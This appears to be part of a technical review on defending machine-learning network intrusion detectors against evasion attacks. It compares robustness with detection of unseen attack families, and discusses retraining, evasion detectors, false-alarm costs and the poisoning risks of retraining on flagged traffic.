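A model that withstands altered versions of known attacks may still miss a new kind of attack. Zaro's original plan was to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, with real unseen attacks only as a check. The check showed that altered attacks were not an adequate substitute, so the paper instead studies the difference between the two.

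Zaro trained four intrusion models and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign flows. To test robustness, Zaro altered flows of known attack types using several evasion methods and recorded the detection rate under the most successful one. To test detection of new attacks, Zaro removed one family, such as port scans, from the training data, retrained the model and measured how many flows of that family it detected. The table gives both detection rates in per cent, the second averaged over six families. Zaro did not run the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, on the second dataset.

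| Intrusion model | CICIDS2017, altered known attacks | CICIDS2017, unseen families | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, altered known attacks | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 76.2 | 99.8 | 83.3 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 40.2 | 99.1 | 71.0 |
| CNN | 90.9 | 25.8 | 96.3 | 28.5 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 22.8 | – | – |

The random forest and XGBoost were equally robust on CICIDS2017, but the random forest detected almost twice as many unseen attacks. Every model detected distributed denial-of-service floods without having trained on them, probably because ordinary denial-of-service floods were still in the training data. XGBoost detected only 10% of unseen port scans and 4% of unseen password-guessing attacks.

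Most of the altered flows were internally inconsistent; for example, a flow's byte rate might not equal its bytes divided by its duration. Zaro repeated the attacks with these relations enforced, and the gap remained. However, the robustness scores depend on the size of the permitted change. When a typical feature could change by a factor of five, the CNN's detection rate on CICIDS2017 fell to 19%, while both tree ensembles stayed above 99%.

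An evasion detector does not fill this gap either. An unaltered attack of a new kind is a clean flow, so a detector working as intended should let it pass. One that measures distance from known traffic might flag the attack, but not reliably. Two anomaly models that Zaro trained only on benign traffic detected on average 10.5% and 4.6% of the unseen attacks at the same 1% threshold. Zaro tested no defence, so it remains unknown whether adversarial training would make new attacks easier or harder to detect.

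### Retraining without altered examples

A three-day experiment by elShehaby and Matrawy suggested that regular retraining to keep up with drift may also weaken evasion attacks. They drew each day's training set at random from all the days so far, to prevent the models from forgetting older attacks. The table shows the results in per cent for PGD attacks that used the first day's gradients throughout. Recall is the share of attacks that the model detected.

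| Intrusion model | Measure | No attack | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | Accuracy | 99.7 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 92.9 |
| Fully connected network | Recall | 100 | 50.1 | 89.6 | 86.1 |
| CNN | Accuracy | 99.7 | 58.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| CNN | Recall | 100 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Linear model | Accuracy | 99.8 | 15.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Linear model | Recall | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

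The fully connected network's accuracy recovered, but it still missed 14% of the attacks on the third day, compared with almost none before the attack. Much of the evasion therefore still worked against this model after retraining.

The linear model's complete recovery is surprising. Its gradient depends only on its weights, so one retraining must have changed them enough that the old attack had no effect. The dataset contains different attacks on different days, which could shift the weights far more than normal daily drift would. On a network that changes less from day to day, an attack based on the previous day's gradients might still work.

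Retraining also does not help against an attacker who doesn't use gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy expect blind changes, such as random padding, to work as well after retraining as before, though such changes work inconsistently in either case.

### The combined error

An evasion succeeds only if the altered flow fools the intrusion model and the evasion detector then misses it:

$$P(\text{evasion}) = P(\text{fools the model}) \times P(\text{detector misses}\mid\text{fools the model})$$

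The second factor can differ from one minus the published true-positive rate, because that rate often includes altered flows that the model would have caught anyway. Those flows may be easier or harder for the detector to recognise than the ones that evade the model.

Robustness training lowers the first factor but can raise the second. In this invented example, an attacker sends 100 altered flows to the same system before and after robustness training.

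| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flows that fool the model | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged by the detector | 57 | 17 |
| Flows that get through | 3 | 3 |

The evasion rate is $0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.03$ before training and $0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.03$ after. Out of 100 flows, the trained model catches 40 more, but the detector was already catching all 40. If the detector still missed only 5% of the remaining evasions, one flow would get through instead of three.

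The two-class vote in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues behaved similarly. Adversarial training helped single networks but brought no further reduction when added to the vote, perhaps because both defences stopped mostly the same flows.

Robustness training could also make the remaining evasions easier to detect, because a robust model forces attackers to make larger changes. In tests by Devos and colleagues, the local outlier factor did better on GROOT forests than on boosted trees, but OC-Score did slightly worse. MANDA's boundary test might also do worse, because it needs the model's confidence to change steeply at the boundary, and adversarial training tends to make that change more gradual. The best detector for an ordinary model may therefore not be the best for a robust one, so operators should test their chosen detector and model together.

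The pair also rejects more clean traffic than either defence alone. If the model wrongly flags a share $f_m$ of benign flows, and the detector flags a share $f_d$ of the benign flows that the model passes, the total is

$$f_{\text{total}} = f_m + (1-f_m)\,f_d$$

The table applies this to the vote's false-positive rates before and after training, with two hypothetical detectors.

| False alarms per million benign flows | No detector | Detector with $f_d$ = 0.1% | Detector with $f_d$ = 5% |
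|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before training | 6,900 | 7,900 | 56,600 |
| Vote after training | 11,300 | 12,300 | 60,700 |

The stricter detector adds about 1,000 false alarms, while robustness training adds about 4,400. The looser detector adds more false alarms than training does. A fair experiment would therefore give each option the same total number of false alarms and compare how many evasions get through. Yun and colleagues observe that papers on detectors often leave out this analysis of the whole system.

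### When to choose which defence

A detector's main practical advantage is that it leaves the intrusion model unchanged. An organisation that bought its model from a vendor may be unable to retrain it but still able to run a detector alongside it. Yun and colleagues point out that the operator can adjust a detector's sensitivity, and that a detector also works with an adversarially trained model. The operator can change a detector's threshold in minutes, without the retraining needed to change the trade-off in a robust model.

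A detector also gives staff information that a robust model does not. If a robust model catches a disguised port scan, the alert looks the same as for any other port scan. An alert from the evasion detector suggests that someone has tried to hide, which may justify a closer look at everything else sent by the machine that sent the traffic. This benefit depends on the detector's precision.

A robust model needs no second decision at run time, which may be reason enough to choose it over a separate detector where messages arrive every 112 microseconds, as on a busy vehicle bus. It also leaves no detector for an attacker to flood and no detector threshold to drift, although the model's own threshold can still drift. Yun and colleagues, whose own work is on detection, rank adversarial training among the strongest defences in practice.

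Detecting evasion attacks runs into the same difficulty as making a classifier robust to them. Tramèr proved that if a detector is reliable against every change of a given size, then a classifier exists that is robust to changes half that size. An operator who doubts that a model can withstand all small changes therefore has as much reason to doubt that a detector can catch them all.

elShehaby and Matrawy question whether most networks need either, since both cost money and expertise, and the attacks they stop are often impractical. For a small organisation that retrains its model regularly anyway, it may be reasonable to start with that and with features that are hard to manipulate. The case for a detector is stronger where intruders have the time and skill to prepare an evasion and a missed attack would be very expensive.

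### Retraining on flagged flows

The detector can also supply examples for training. elShehaby and Matrawy describe adaptive continuous adversarial training (ACAT), which adds newly detected adversarial flows to the model's continuing training. The model thus learns from evasions that attackers have tried as well as those a researcher thought of.

This kind of training is the most likely to produce the 3-and-3 result above. The detector supplies only evasions it has caught, so the model mainly learns to stop flows that the detector was already stopping. The three evasions that got through are missing from the training data, though the model may still learn something general that covers them. It can also stop flows like those it was trained on if the detector later fails or falls behind. But the evasion rate will probably not fall as fast as the model's error rate.

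False alarms are a more immediate problem. In the earlier example network, the detector with a 5% false-positive rate flagged about 50,000 clean flows a day and only 98 adversarial ones. If the operator added all the flagged flows to the training data as malicious, most of those labels would be wrong. The model would learn to flag ordinary traffic, even though nobody had attacked the training process.

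An attacker can make this worse by deliberately corrupting the training data, which is called poisoning. Apruzzese and colleagues considered poisoning unlikely because intruders rarely have access to the data, but automatic retraining gives them that access by adding any traffic that triggers the detector to the training set. An intruder could send harmless flows that resemble the company's backup traffic but are odd enough to be flagged. After a few rounds of retraining, the model might block the backups.

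The opposite error, treating an evasion as benign, is harder to notice. Live traffic has no labels, so an operator who retrains daily may label everything that passed both checks as benign. Every successful evasion then becomes a training example of benign traffic, and similar evasions may be more likely to pass. Ordinary continual retraining carries the same risk. elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment avoided it by retraining on the dataset's own labels, which contain some errors but do not depend on the model's predictions.

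An analyst should therefore confirm flagged flows before they enter the training set, which is feasible for 150 alarms a day but not for 50,000. Limiting the flows accepted from any one source also helps. With a limit of ten per retraining, 1,000 decoys from one computer would add only ten wrong examples. Before a new model goes live, the operator can test it on a fixed set of verified traffic, including old attacks and routine jobs such as backups, and keep the previous model if the new one does worse on either.
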